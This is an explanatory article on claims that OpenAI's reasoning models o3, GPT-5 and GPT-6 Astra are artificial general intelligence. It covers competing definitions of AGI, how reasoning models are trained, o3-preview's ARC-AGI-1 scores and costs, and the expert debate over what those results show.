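# Claims that the reasoning models o3, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra are artificial general intelligence

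## What reasoning models are and what people meant by AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive ability. People in the field agree on little beyond that rough definition. Even so, from December 2024 onward, commentators and then AI executives said that particular models were, or might be, AGI. Most of the argument was about o3, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, which are reasoning models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. A reasoning model is a kind of language model that writes out long intermediate working before it answers. Whether any of the three is AGI depends partly on what it can do and partly on how AGI is defined.

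### How a reasoning model differs from an earlier chatbot

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Developers first run the model over a vast body of text and adjust its internal settings until it predicts the next token well. They then refine it with further training. For the chatbots of 2022 to 2024, a central part of this was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. These chatbots began answering at once. Researchers found that asking them to work step by step improved the results, but developers had not specifically trained them to make use of those steps.

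The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by an international group of experts, illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is as dark as night in the morning, lives high up until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. A system without reasoning immediately answered "a sugar cube", then had to justify this by saying that sugar is white but a lump of it looks dark in coffee. A reasoning system went through the riddle line by line, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, noted that heights and drowning have little to do with pencils or candles, and chose the coffee bean. A model that starts with a wrong answer tends to keep justifying it because the answer is already in its output. A model that first writes out its working, called a chain of thought, can make its mistakes there before it settles on an answer.

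OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The announcement, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), credits the improvement to reinforcement learning on the chain of thought and gives few particulars. Outsiders could not inspect the working either, since OpenAI showed users a summary in place of the raw text, partly for competitive reasons. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe of its own four months later, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model receives a question with a known answer, say a competition mathematics problem, and writes sixteen attempts at it, each with its own chain of thought. A simple program checks the final answers; for programming tasks it runs the code against test cases. Nobody grades the reasoning. Each attempt $i$ then gets a number,

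$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward that the attempt earned. Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. Suppose that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the sixteen are right. (Ignore the further reward for laying out the answer in the required format.) The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all sixteen are right, or all wrong, no attempt stands out and the model learns nothing from that question.

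This was enough to raise an early version of DeepSeek's model from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, a hard American mathematics exam for high-school students. Its responses grew steadily longer during training, although the reward did not depend on length. The model also began to re-check its work and change its approach, and at one stage it suddenly started using the word "wait" often.

The computing power a model uses while answering is called test-time compute, to distinguish it from the computing power used in training. A reasoning model uses more of it the longer it works, and hard questions can take a great deal. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with test-time compute plotted on a logarithmic scale, which means that each further gain required multiplying the compute. On the 2024 AIME, the ordinary chatbot model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt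 per problem. o1's score rose to 83% when its most common answer from 64 attempts was used, and to 93% when a separate scoring function picked from 1,000 attempts.

The same model therefore has three scores on one exam. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, distinguish three ways of using more computing: a single longer chain of thought, a large batch of complete attempts followed by a vote or choice, and a search that abandons unpromising attempts halfway. They argue that a score belongs to the whole arrangement, including the prompt, the selection rule and the computing budget. More computing does not always help, because when a fallible scorer picks the final answer, a larger batch contains more wrong answers that happen to score well. The amount of computing also varies widely. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, mention a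 puzzle that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning and on which Gemini's Deep Think mode used 138,000.

The training method also needs answers that a program can check, which biases it toward subjects like mathematics and programming and away from tasks like writing condolence letters. When OpenAI asked people to compare anonymous answers, they preferred o1-preview, the early release of o1, to GPT-4o by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. At the end of 2025, Chollet and colleagues thought AI could reliably take over a task if the training text covered the subject and the task gave a checkable signal of success. People usually call the resulting profile "jagged", meaning that the models are superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others that people find easy. OpenAI cautioned that outscoring PhD-holders on a science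 test did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects". Whether such a model counts as AGI depends on the definition used, even among definitions that agree about people and pocket calculators.

### Four definitions of AGI

The best-known definition of AGI, from OpenAI's April 2018 charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects older definitions, including one that predates the charter, on which human-level AI would imply that machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. The charter's definition is demanding. A system must work without a person checking each step, and it must do better than human workers, not just match them. The work is not limited to desk jobs, so on a literal reading it includes nursing and bricklaying.

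The charter's definition is attractive because the evidence would come from the economy, where no company can produce it by choosing a favorable test. But as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, the charter leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means, and counting occupations could easily give a different result from counting hours or wages. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, raised a deeper objection in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and she asked why any of that should set the threshold for intelligence.

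OpenAI also defines AGI much more loosely, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", in both *Planning for AGI and beyond* and *Our vision for the future of AGI*. Johnson objected that nobody can measure this. The definition doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or which tools. *Planning for AGI and beyond* also describes the first AGI as "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", so readers should probably not expect a clear moment when AGI arrives. Under this definition, someone who finds a model quicker and better informed than most people can call it AGI, and no test result will prove them wrong. In April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the company's AGI mission in *Our principles* without defining the term.

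In a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet instead defined the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure accounts for the system's priors (what it knew beforehand), its experience (how much relevant material it has had to learn from) and how hard it is to generalise from these to the tasks. It sets no threshold for AGI. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's ARC-AGI test of learning new rules from very little evidence, gives one on its page *ARC-AGI Series*, which defines AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans".

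The argument for it is that a system with enough training data or built-in knowledge can reach any level of skill at one task and still be helpless at the next. If someone who has studied chess for ten years draws with someone who learned the rules last month, most people would call the beginner the better learner. ARC Prize therefore calls automating most valuable work "a useful goal" but "an incorrect measure of intelligence". An employer, or a worker whose job the system takes, could fairly reply that it makes no difference how the system acquired its skill.

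The older standard is that an AGI can do any cognitive task a human can do. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) gives a typical wording, "any intellectual task that a human can perform", and compares the AI with a competent person. Early hopes for AI were similarly broad. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* The term came later. Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 when writing about automated military production and operations, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of Google DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026).

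Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, held GPT-6 Astra to this standard in September 2026. The standard's weakness is that the list of human cognitive tasks has no end, so a sceptic can always look for another task that a model fails, and a company can keep adding narrow skills to a model until it looks general. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) tries to limit the problem by using a fixed set of abilities that well-educated people commonly have. It specifies that its definition covers human-level AI as opposed to "economy-level AI".

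### One imagined system

Suppose a company builds a system called Ledger. Its engineers take one occupation at a time, gather millions of worked examples for each, and train Ledger until it outperforms the professionals. Ledger keeps books, drafts contracts, writes software and reads X-rays, and it uses robots to stack warehouses and weld. It needs no supervision. After ten years it is better than people at well over half of all paid work, by any measure. Ledger then fully meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

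Suppose Ledger is given a card game that somebody invented last night. A ten-year-old could learn it in a few rounds, but Ledger would need its engineers' help and fifty thousand practice games. By Chollet's definition, it falls far short of AGI, and adding another hundred occupations would not help, because its makers would have to train it for each one. It also fails the older standard, because learning a new card game is a cognitive task that people can do. Reasonable people could still disagree about whether Ledger is generally smarter than humans.

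Conversely, a system could meet ARC Prize's threshold on its first day but not the charter's. A hypothetical system called Novice, for example, might learn as fast as any person from as little instruction, but know almost nothing so far. It would need years of study to meet the charter's threshold.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tried the same sort of exercise on a claim that people do make, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held up under a definition based on task performance, but not under definitions based on learning efficiency, psychological profile or position on a ladder of capabilities. The economic definition gave no verdict because evidence that the systems were replacing labour was lacking. A single author chose the definitions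 and did all the scoring, so the tally is not worth much as a measurement. The paper is more useful for its attention to who writes the definitions. A firm that profits from a particular verdict may still write a sound definition, but it has a conflict of interest in judging whether a system meets it.

### Opinions, remarks and declarations

So it matters who says that AGI has arrived, and in what capacity. An economist who writes on his blog that a model is AGI is giving a commentator's opinion, which binds nobody, and he can use any definition of AGI or none.

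Executives speak with more inside knowledge but also more self-interest. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, hedged when he told reporters at a briefing on GPT-6 Astra that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI, posted more bluntly that "AGI has arrived".

A formal company declaration would be a published statement, in the company's own name, that a particular system meets a stated definition. It could have consequences. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, and its contract with Microsoft once tied some of Microsoft's rights to whether AGI existed. A remark can easily be reported as a declaration. For example, Information Age ran the headline "OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here" above an article that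 attributes the words to Brockman.

The main cases, in order of date:

- 20 December 2024: OpenAI announces o3, and ARC Prize publishes test results for a version that OpenAI never released, o3-preview.
- 16 April 2025: OpenAI releases o3, a different model from o3-preview, and the economist Tyler Cowen declares it AGI.
- 7 August 2025: OpenAI launches GPT-5.
- October 2025: *A Definition of AGI* scores GPT-5 against a written list of abilities.
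- Early September 2026: OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra, and Brockman speaks of an "AGI era".

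## How o3 scored 87.5% on an abstraction test in December 2024

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, at the end of a series of livestreams before Christmas. The public could not use the model yet and could judge it only by its test scores. The score that prompted talk of AGI was 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the first generation of Chollet's test. GPT-4o had scored 5%.

### What the puzzles ask for

Chollet published the test in 2019 with *On the Measure of Intelligence*, as a way to measure intelligence as he defines it. Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of grids. A grid is a rectangle of cells, at most 30 by 30, and each cell has one of ten colours. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then sees a new input grid and has to produce the matching output grid.

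A made-up puzzle uses 3-by-3 grids, and each grid in its three example pairs is black except for one coloured cell. In the first pair, a red cell moves from the top left corner of the input to the top right corner of the output. The rule could be to reflect the grid left to right, turn it a quarter clockwise, or move the coloured cell two places to the right. In the second pair, a blue cell moves from the middle of the left edge to the middle of the right edge. A quarter turn would have moved it to the middle of the top edge, so the rule can't be a quarter turn. In the third pair, a green cell moves from the bottom right corner to the bottom left, which rules out moving two places to the right. Reflection fits all three pairs. The test input has a yellow cell in the top left corner and a red one in the middle of the bottom row. Reflecting it puts the yellow cell in the top right corner and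 leaves the red one where it is.

The answer has to match in every single cell, as Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, explain, so eight cells out of nine would earn nothing. The solver gets two attempts at each test input, partly because some puzzles are ambiguous. (Chollet's original rules allowed three.)

Real puzzles are usually somewhat harder than this one. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) describes one that o3 got wrong even with its largest computing budget. The grid contains single blue squares and some rectangles, and the solver has to draw lines between the blue squares and turn blue any rectangle that a line crosses.

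Solving the puzzles takes no language or facts about the world. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024), it takes only the basic ideas about objects, counting and shape that children typically have before they are four. A language model has one handicap because it receives each grid as rows of digits, each digit standing for a colour, while a person sees a picture.

The full collection has 1,000 puzzles. Eight hundred are public, 400 of them easy ones for training and 400 harder ones for evaluation. ARC Prize keeps another 100 private and runs competition entries on them offline. It can't test a model like o3 this way, because o3 runs on OpenAI's computers and testers have to send OpenAI the puzzles. ARC Prize tests such models on a semi-private set of 100 more puzzles. It has not published these, but they could leak because it sends them to the company running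 each commercial model it tests.

### Scores before o3

Language models did badly on this test for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Nathan Lambert's *OpenAI's o3* (2024) reproduces a longer list that Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, posted when o3 came out. It gives 2% for GPT-4, 21% for o1-preview on the public puzzles (it got 18% on the semi-private ones), 32% for o1 at its high setting and about 50% for o1 pro, a version of o1 that uses more computing. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet contrasts o3's result with the four years that models took to get from 0% to 5%. That is accurate, but it leaves out the o1 models, which had already reached about 50% in the preceding months.

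Specialised programs had done better than chatbots. The first public competition, in 2020, ended with a top score of 20%, and by early 2024 the record was 33%. Then ARC Prize offered $600,000 to the first team to reach 85% on the private set. Entrants had to solve 100 puzzles in under 12 hours on one graphics processor, with no internet access. No team reached 85%. A team called MindsAI came closest with 55.5% but would not publish its code, so first place went to the ARChitects with 53.5%.

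Many of the best entries briefly retrained a small language model on each puzzle's example pairs before asking it for the answer. Another approach was to have a language model write computer programs, run them on the example pairs, and keep the ones that gave the right outputs. Ryan Greenblatt did this with GPT-4o, generating thousands of programs per puzzle, and scored 43% on the semi-private set. The 5% usually quoted for GPT-4o came from simply asking it for the answer. That score is lower than o3's partly because GPT-4o gave one quick answer, while o3 generated a very large number of slower ones.

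Competition entries also tended to solve different puzzles from one another. By December 2024, a large pool of entries that used little compute could together score 81% on the private set. Chollet included this figure in the o3 announcement, but it got much less attention than o3 did.

### The test of o3-preview

ARC Prize tested o3-preview, the unreleased version of o3, with either 6 or 1,024 samples per puzzle, settings that OpenAI chose. A sample is a complete attempt with its own chain of thought. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell assumed that the final answer was the grid that came up most often among the samples. Under such a vote, the model can succeed even when most samples are wrong, for example if 400 of the 1,024 give the right grid and the other 624 are scattered over dozens of wrong ones.

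The prompt was plain. It asked the model to find the common rule and apply it, and Brandon McKinzie of OpenAI denied that clever prompting had anything to do with the result. These are the figures that ARC Prize published:

| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Score | Tokens used | Minutes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 1.3 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 13.8 |
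| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | not given |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | not given |

A score on 100 puzzles can include a fraction of a percent because some puzzles have more than one test input. ARC Prize labels the 6-sample runs "high efficiency" and the 1,024-sample runs "low efficiency", but most other writers call them "low compute" and "high compute", respectively.

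On the semi-private set, the larger run used 5.7 billion tokens over 102,400 samples, or about 56,000 tokens per sample, and the smaller run used the same number per sample. That is long but plausible for a single chain of thought. On the public set, the 6-sample run used about 46,000 tokens per sample, while the 1,024-sample run used about 23,000 on the same puzzles. ARC Prize does not explain the difference.

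The public puzzles had been online for years, so a model might do well on them because it had seen them before. Chollet and colleagues check for this by comparing a system's scores on the two sets. They treat a gap of more than 10 points as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the system has adapted to particular puzzles more than it has learned to solve puzzles in general. o3-preview passed this check, with gaps of 7.1 and 4 points.

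The 87.5% score was above the prize's 85% threshold but could not win, because the prize required entries to run offline on the private set and have published code. The 75.7% score took first place on a separate leaderboard for commercial models, which had a spending limit of $10,000. The 1,024-sample run was far over that limit.

### How people do on the same puzzles

Human scores on ARC-AGI-1 vary widely. The highest, 97% and 98%, come from two people who tried the original private puzzles and together solved all 100. But two people are a tiny sample, and Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) later acknowledged in *ARC-AGI-2* that the hidden puzzles never had an official human baseline measured under consistent conditions.

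The largest study, *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Most participants got five puzzles, drawn at random from the public training set or the public evaluation set, with three attempts at each and no time limit. On average they solved 76.2% of the training puzzles and 64.2% of the evaluation puzzles. If only the first two attempts count, as in the rules for AI, the averages fall to 72.6% and 60.2%. In an earlier study, people solved 83.8%, but it used only 40 puzzles, all from the easier training set.

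Scores varied widely between participants. On the evaluation set, about a third solved every puzzle they tried and a sixth solved none. About a quarter dropped out before finishing, some perhaps out of boredom. LeGris and colleagues therefore recalculated the two-attempt average, getting 52.4% if the dropouts had failed all their remaining puzzles and 65.4% if they had solved them all. For 790 of the 800 puzzles, at least one person found the solution within three attempts, even though only ten or twelve people worked on each puzzle.

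The fairest comparison between o3-preview and people uses the 400 public evaluation puzzles, which both the model and a large crowd attempted. With two attempts, the average crowd worker, paid a few dollars, scored 60.2%, while o3-preview scored 82.8% with 6 samples and 91.5% with 1,024. The two testers scored higher, at 97% and 98%, but on different puzzles. No comparable human score exists for the semi-private set on which o3-preview scored 87.5%.

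Some later summaries are imprecise about the human scores. Chollet and colleagues write that o3-preview passed "the nominal human baseline", without saying which one. A table in *ARC-AGI-2 + ARC Prize 2025 is Live!* (ARC Prize, March 2025) gives 98% for a human panel, counting a puzzle as solved if at least two people solved it, and 64.2% for the average person. A note under the table labels all the scores as two-attempt scores, but 64.2% is the crowd's average after three attempts.

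### What the run cost

Published estimates for the 1,024-sample run on the semi-private set go from about $3,400 per puzzle to about $30,000. The run itself never changed, and neither did the number of tokens. But o3-preview never went on sale, so it had no price, and ARC Prize had to borrow the price of some other OpenAI model:

$$\text{cost} = \text{tokens (in millions)} \times \text{assumed price per million tokens}$$

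The first stand-in was o1, at $60 per million tokens. The 6-sample run used 33.5 million tokens, and 33.5 × $60 is $2,010, or about $20 for each of the 100 puzzles. In March 2025 ARC Prize decided that o1-pro was a better match. Its figures from then imply a price of about $600, so every estimate rose tenfold. In December 2025 it switched again, to the $80 price of a later model called o3-pro. For the semi-private set the three assumptions work out as follows:

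| Assumed price per million tokens | 6 samples: total (per puzzle) | 1,024 samples: total (per puzzle) |
|---|---|---|
| $60 (o1) | $2,010 ($20) | $342,000 ($3,420) |
| about $600 (o1-pro) | $20,100 ($201) | $3.42 million ($34,200) |
| $80 (o3-pro) | $2,680 ($27) | $456,000 ($4,560) |

Most published cost figures correspond to one in this table. In January 2025, Pfister and Jud put the cost of the 87.5% run at about $346,000. This is based on the same $60 price, but calculated by multiplying the small run's $2,010 cost by 172, since ARC Prize had described the large run as using 172 times as much compute. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* reports the March 2025 change from about $3,400 per puzzle to as much as $30,000, which is the $34,200 in the second row rounded down.

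In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet and colleagues put the cost per puzzle at $200 for the small run and $20,000 for the large one. The $200 matches the o1-pro price, but at that price the large run should cost about $34,000 per puzzle. The $20,000 doesn't match any of the three prices and is probably best read as a rough order of magnitude. Both figures were still in the January 2026 version of the paper, a month after ARC Prize's own web page had moved to the much lower price.

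Three of the four costs in that web page's table use the $80 price, but the 6-sample run on the public puzzles is still listed at the o1-pro figure of $66,772, or $167 per puzzle. At $80 it would be about $8,900, or $22 per puzzle. The table therefore makes public puzzles appear to cost six times as much as semi-private ones, although they used fewer tokens each.

Cost estimates for the public puzzles also caused some confusion at the time. The large public run used about 86 times as many tokens as the small one, so at $60 per million tokens it comes to $570,000. Willison had reasonably multiplied the original $6,677 for the small run by 172 and got $1,148,444. Mitchell wrote of more than $1 million "to solve 100 little puzzles", about three times the cost of the 100 semi-private puzzles at the price then in use.

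The choice of price also affects whether o3-preview qualified for first place. The leaderboard's rules, which Lambert quotes, allowed $10,000 for all 500 puzzles, public and semi-private together. The two small runs cost about $8,700 at the $60 price, which is within the limit, but about $11,600 at $80, which exceeds it, although the semi-private run alone stays well under the limit. These are all retail prices, and OpenAI's own spending on electricity and hardware is unknown.

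ARC Prize had paid people to solve these puzzles, and from that it estimated that a person would solve them for roughly $5 each. At the latest price, the 6-sample run cost about five times as much per puzzle, and the 1,024-sample run about 900 times as much. The extra samples raised the semi-private score by 11.8 points, so each additional puzzle solved cost about $38,000.

The $5 figure is also uncertain. In March 2025 ARC Prize reported that it had actually paid people $17 per puzzle, including attendance fees of $115 to $150, and guessed that the minimum was between $2 and $5. The crowd workers in *H-ARC* earned $10 for about five puzzles, plus a possible $1 bonus, and got many of them wrong. The cheaper o3-preview run, at $27 per puzzle, looks almost competitive with the $17 figure, but the more expensive run doesn't look competitive with any of these figures.

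### Training on the training set

According to the announcement, OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of the 400 easy puzzles. ARC Prize labelled the model "tuned" in its chart. OpenAI had given no further details, and ARC Prize had not yet tested a version without this training.

Some readers thought this undermined the result, and Zvi Mowshowitz collected the exchanges in *o3, Oh My*. Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, thought the disclosure raised serious questions about the announcement, and later said a true AGI would not need to practise on the training set. Another commenter cited ARC Prize's early estimate that o3 would score under 30% on the forthcoming ARC-AGI-2, and concluded that o3 reasoned no better than its predecessor and had merely practised.

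OpenAI staff answered that they had not built a special version for the test. Rhythm Garg, who worked on o3, called the model "fully general" and described the ARC puzzles as "a tiny fraction of the broader o3 train distribution". Garg added that OpenAI had done no further training on ARC afterwards and that the team had not been thinking about ARC when it trained the model. The word "tuned" suggests that OpenAI took a finished model and trained it further on ARC puzzles, and Mitchell understood it that way. In Garg's account, the 300 puzzles were instead a few among a huge number of other training examples. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI has not published the training data.

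Either way, OpenAI broke no rule. The training puzzles are meant to show solvers the format and the basic ideas behind the harder puzzles, and the competition entrants relied on them much more than OpenAI did. One collection available to competitors held 400,000 additional ARC-like puzzles. Mowshowitz thought that o3's 300 examples and simple prompt were, if anything, to its credit. That seems right when o3 is compared with the ARChitects, but less convincing when it is compared with *H-ARC*'s crowd workers, who had one practice puzzle and a short quiz before they began.

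Defenders also pointed to other results OpenAI announced that day, which training on 300 coloured-grid puzzles could hardly explain. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished mathematics problems, up from a previous best of 2%. It also reported 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions on which o1 had scored 78%. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix problems in real software, it reported 71.7%. An estimated rating of 2727 on the programming-contest site Codeforces would have ranked o3 about 175th among human competitors.

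These results make it unlikely that o3 was only good at ARC puzzles, but they don't show how much of the 87.5% came from having trained on 300 of them. To find out, someone would have had to train the same model without those puzzles and give it the same test with the same number of samples. Mitchell asked for such a comparison the day after the announcement, but neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize published one.

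The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored lower than o3-preview, but the drop doesn't show how much training on the 300 puzzles had helped. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) relays OpenAI's statement that it had not trained the released model directly on ARC-AGI. (The same page says o3-preview's training covered 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". Literally, that would be 750 puzzles, including many of the public evaluation ones, but it is probably a loose restatement of the December disclosure.) However, the released o3 was also a different model, with less test-time compute and extra training for use as a chat product, and any of these changes could have lowered its score.

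## Whether the December 2024 score was evidence of general intelligence

### Who drew the conclusion

On 6 December 2024, two weeks before o3, Vahid Kazemi, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote in a post reproduced by Windows Central, "In my opinion we have already achieved AGI", and added that o1 made this even clearer. He defined AGI as being "better than most humans at most tasks", and conceded that the models were not better than every human at every task. In response to the complaint that language models only follow recipes, he wrote that the scientific method is also a recipe, that scientists get their intuition from trial and error, and that "there's nothing that can't be learned with examples".

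Kazemi's definition resembles OpenAI's looser one, about systems generally smarter than humans, and has the same weakness, because nobody has a list of tasks to count. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI Employee Says They've "Already Achieved AGI"*, called the definition convenient and unconventional, and pointed out that no AI could yet compete with human workers in any general way. The remark about examples wouldn't persuade Chollet either, because his definition depends on how many examples a system needs. The imaginary Ledger could also learn a card game from examples if it had fifty thousand of them. *Have We Achieved General AI* (2024), a reply to Kazemi, predicted that people would argue for a long time before agreeing that AGI had arrived.

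Goldman (2024) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'* that when o3 came out, some people immediately asked whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. Mowshowitz's *o3, Oh My* records two people who said it had. Yana Welinder based the claim on the ARC score and later hedged to "partial AGI". Evan Mays, a member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also said that o3 was AGI, then deleted the post. The legal scholars Frazier, Rozenshtein and Salib (2024) concluded more cautiously, in *OpenAI's Latest Model Shows AGI Is Inevitable. Now What?*, that AGI was certain to come. They compared o3's ARC score of 87.5% with a human score of 85%, which probably comes from an early estimate based on the easier training puzzles.

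Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought people were "overindexing" on the ARC result. He said that people have a long history of declaring that some test requires superintelligence, then being disappointed by the model that passes it. He thought a result could be real and important without showing what people want it to show. Brown was still excited about o3, most of all its FrontierMath score, and he expected progress to continue at the pace that had led from o1 to o3 in three months. A month later, Altman wrote of AGI, "nor have we built it" (Fortune, 2025).

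Mowshowitz also thought o3 was not AGI, but said it would be if it were as good at most tasks as it was at coding and mathematics. A reader of the post thought o3 would not be AGI even then, because it would still lack long-term memory and the ability to keep learning, and because OpenAI had not designed it for messy tasks in which it must find the relevant information and ignore the rest. On this view, a model could do well on exam-like questions in every subject and still be far from AGI.

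### Why Chollet called it a breakthrough

Chollet's enthusiasm came from a theory about what earlier language models couldn't do. In the ARC Prize announcement, he describes such a model as a store of millions of small programs absorbed from human writing. Given a prompt, the model fetches one of these programs and applies it. This approach fails when no stored program fits, and Chollet thought that making GPT-4 bigger would never have fixed the problem.

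Suppose a model has learned one program for reflecting a grid and another for recolouring the largest shape, but has never seen the two together. If it can only retrieve stored programs, it will fail a puzzle that requires both. To solve the puzzle, it has to build a new program from those two, and Chollet credited the o-series models with this ability. This would be a form of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on stored knowledge.

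Chollet said that outsiders could only speculate about how o3 did this. He guessed that it searches through possible chains of thought, treating each as a program written in ordinary language. He compared the process to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that explores a tree of possible moves and concentrates on the promising branches. On this account, a second model would rate o3's reasoning steps, and o3 would backtrack when a branch failed. The chain it ended up with would be the new program for that puzzle.

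Chollet saw two weaknesses in such a system. A program in ordinary language can't run on the example grids the way computer code can, so the system has to rely on the second model's judgement, which might be wrong on unfamiliar material. He also believed o3 depended on chains of thought that human experts had written and labelled, whereas AlphaZero learns a game by playing against itself.

Nat McAleese of OpenAI gave a simpler description, which doesn't mention a tree or a second model. He called o1 "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and said that o3 came from scaling up that training further. Nathan Lambert, then at the Allen Institute for AI, was also speculating from outside OpenAI. He thought the talk of tree search was misguided and that o1 and o3 could be "just the forward passes from one language model", meaning one model writing one token after another. Mitchell,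 who quotes both accounts in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, wrote that she didn't know which was right.

The published token counts fit the simpler account, which involves no tree search. Chollet said o3 could use tens of millions of tokens on one puzzle because it had to explore an enormous number of paths. But the large run made 1,024 separate attempts at each puzzle, and at about 56,000 tokens each, they add up to 57 million. Each attempt could still include some kind of search, but 56,000 tokens are too few for an enormous one. It is also doubtful that o3 depended on reasoning written by experts. DeepSeek's model learned to re-check its work without anyone grading its reasoning, though OpenAI may have trained o3 differently.

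None of this rules out a looser version of Chollet's account. Within one chain of thought, a model can propose a rule, reject it when it fails on the second example and try another. In their January 2026 report, Chollet and colleagues quote a passage in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 expresses doubt about its solution to a puzzle and re-examines the arrangement of boxes. If o3 worked this way, it was assembling new solutions while it answered. Chollet called the score a breakthrough because he believed o3 did this.

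### Why he still denied that o3 was AGI

In the same announcement, Chollet wrote, "I don't think o3 is AGI yet." He had designed ARC to draw attention to an unsolved problem, and had said many times that passing it would not prove AGI. o3 also failed some puzzles that people find very easy, and left about 9% of the public puzzles unsolved even with 1,024 attempts. On ARC-AGI-2, the next generation of the test, Chollet expected a smart person with no training to score over 95%, far above the early estimate of o3's score.

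o3's failures on easy puzzles may not mean what Chollet thought, because o3 may have understood some of the rules it failed to apply. The researcher Mikel Bober-Irizar examined the puzzles that o3 got wrong and attributed much of the difficulty to the size of the grids. People find a big grid about as easy as a small one, but language models lose track of the digits. When Bober-Irizar enlarged the puzzles without changing their solutions, o1-mini, a smaller model in the o1 family, solved 80% fewer of them.

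As Mowshowitz noticed, if the older models failed because they couldn't keep track of a whole grid, o3 may have scored much higher partly because it was the first that could. Some of the rise from GPT-4o's 5% would then reflect better reading of long grids, and the improvement in reasoning would be smaller than it looked. The enlargement test used o1-mini, so it doesn't show how much of o3's gain came from reading grids better.

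Chollet also wrote that AGI will be here when inventing tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI "becomes simply impossible". No score can satisfy this criterion by itself, since someone might still invent such a task, but one good task is enough to show that AGI has not arrived. Its advantage is that a company can't meet it by training for a particular test. The economist Robin Hanson similarly argued, in discussing o3, that it is useful to find things AI can't do and measure its progress on them, but "crazy wrong" to declare AGI whenever it reaches human level on the latest one. Hanson expected there might be dozens more such tests. Mowshowitz doubted that, because few tests had been designed, as ARC had, to be hard to pass without general intelligence.

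However, the criterion is very strict, because it applies regardless of why a task is hard for the machine. If people can always follow a larger grid than a model can, then a model that did all the world's office work could still fail to be AGI because it miscounted coloured squares. Someone who thinks "general" means having no such gaps will accept that, but an employer probably won't.

Marcus agreed with Chollet's verdict and argued in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect* that passing ARC might be necessary for AGI but was certainly not sufficient. Marcus also complained that OpenAI had shown nothing about open-ended problems, for which it couldn't generate large amounts of practice material in advance. That was a fair description of the evidence in December. Marcus took the name o3 as a strong hint that the model's scope was limited, since OpenAI would have called a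 truly robust model GPT-5. This argument is much weaker, because companies name products for many reasons. A day later, *o3 "ARC AGI" postmortem megathread* added that the charts had left out an MIT laboratory's result, about halfway between o1 and o3, and so made the jump look bigger than it was.

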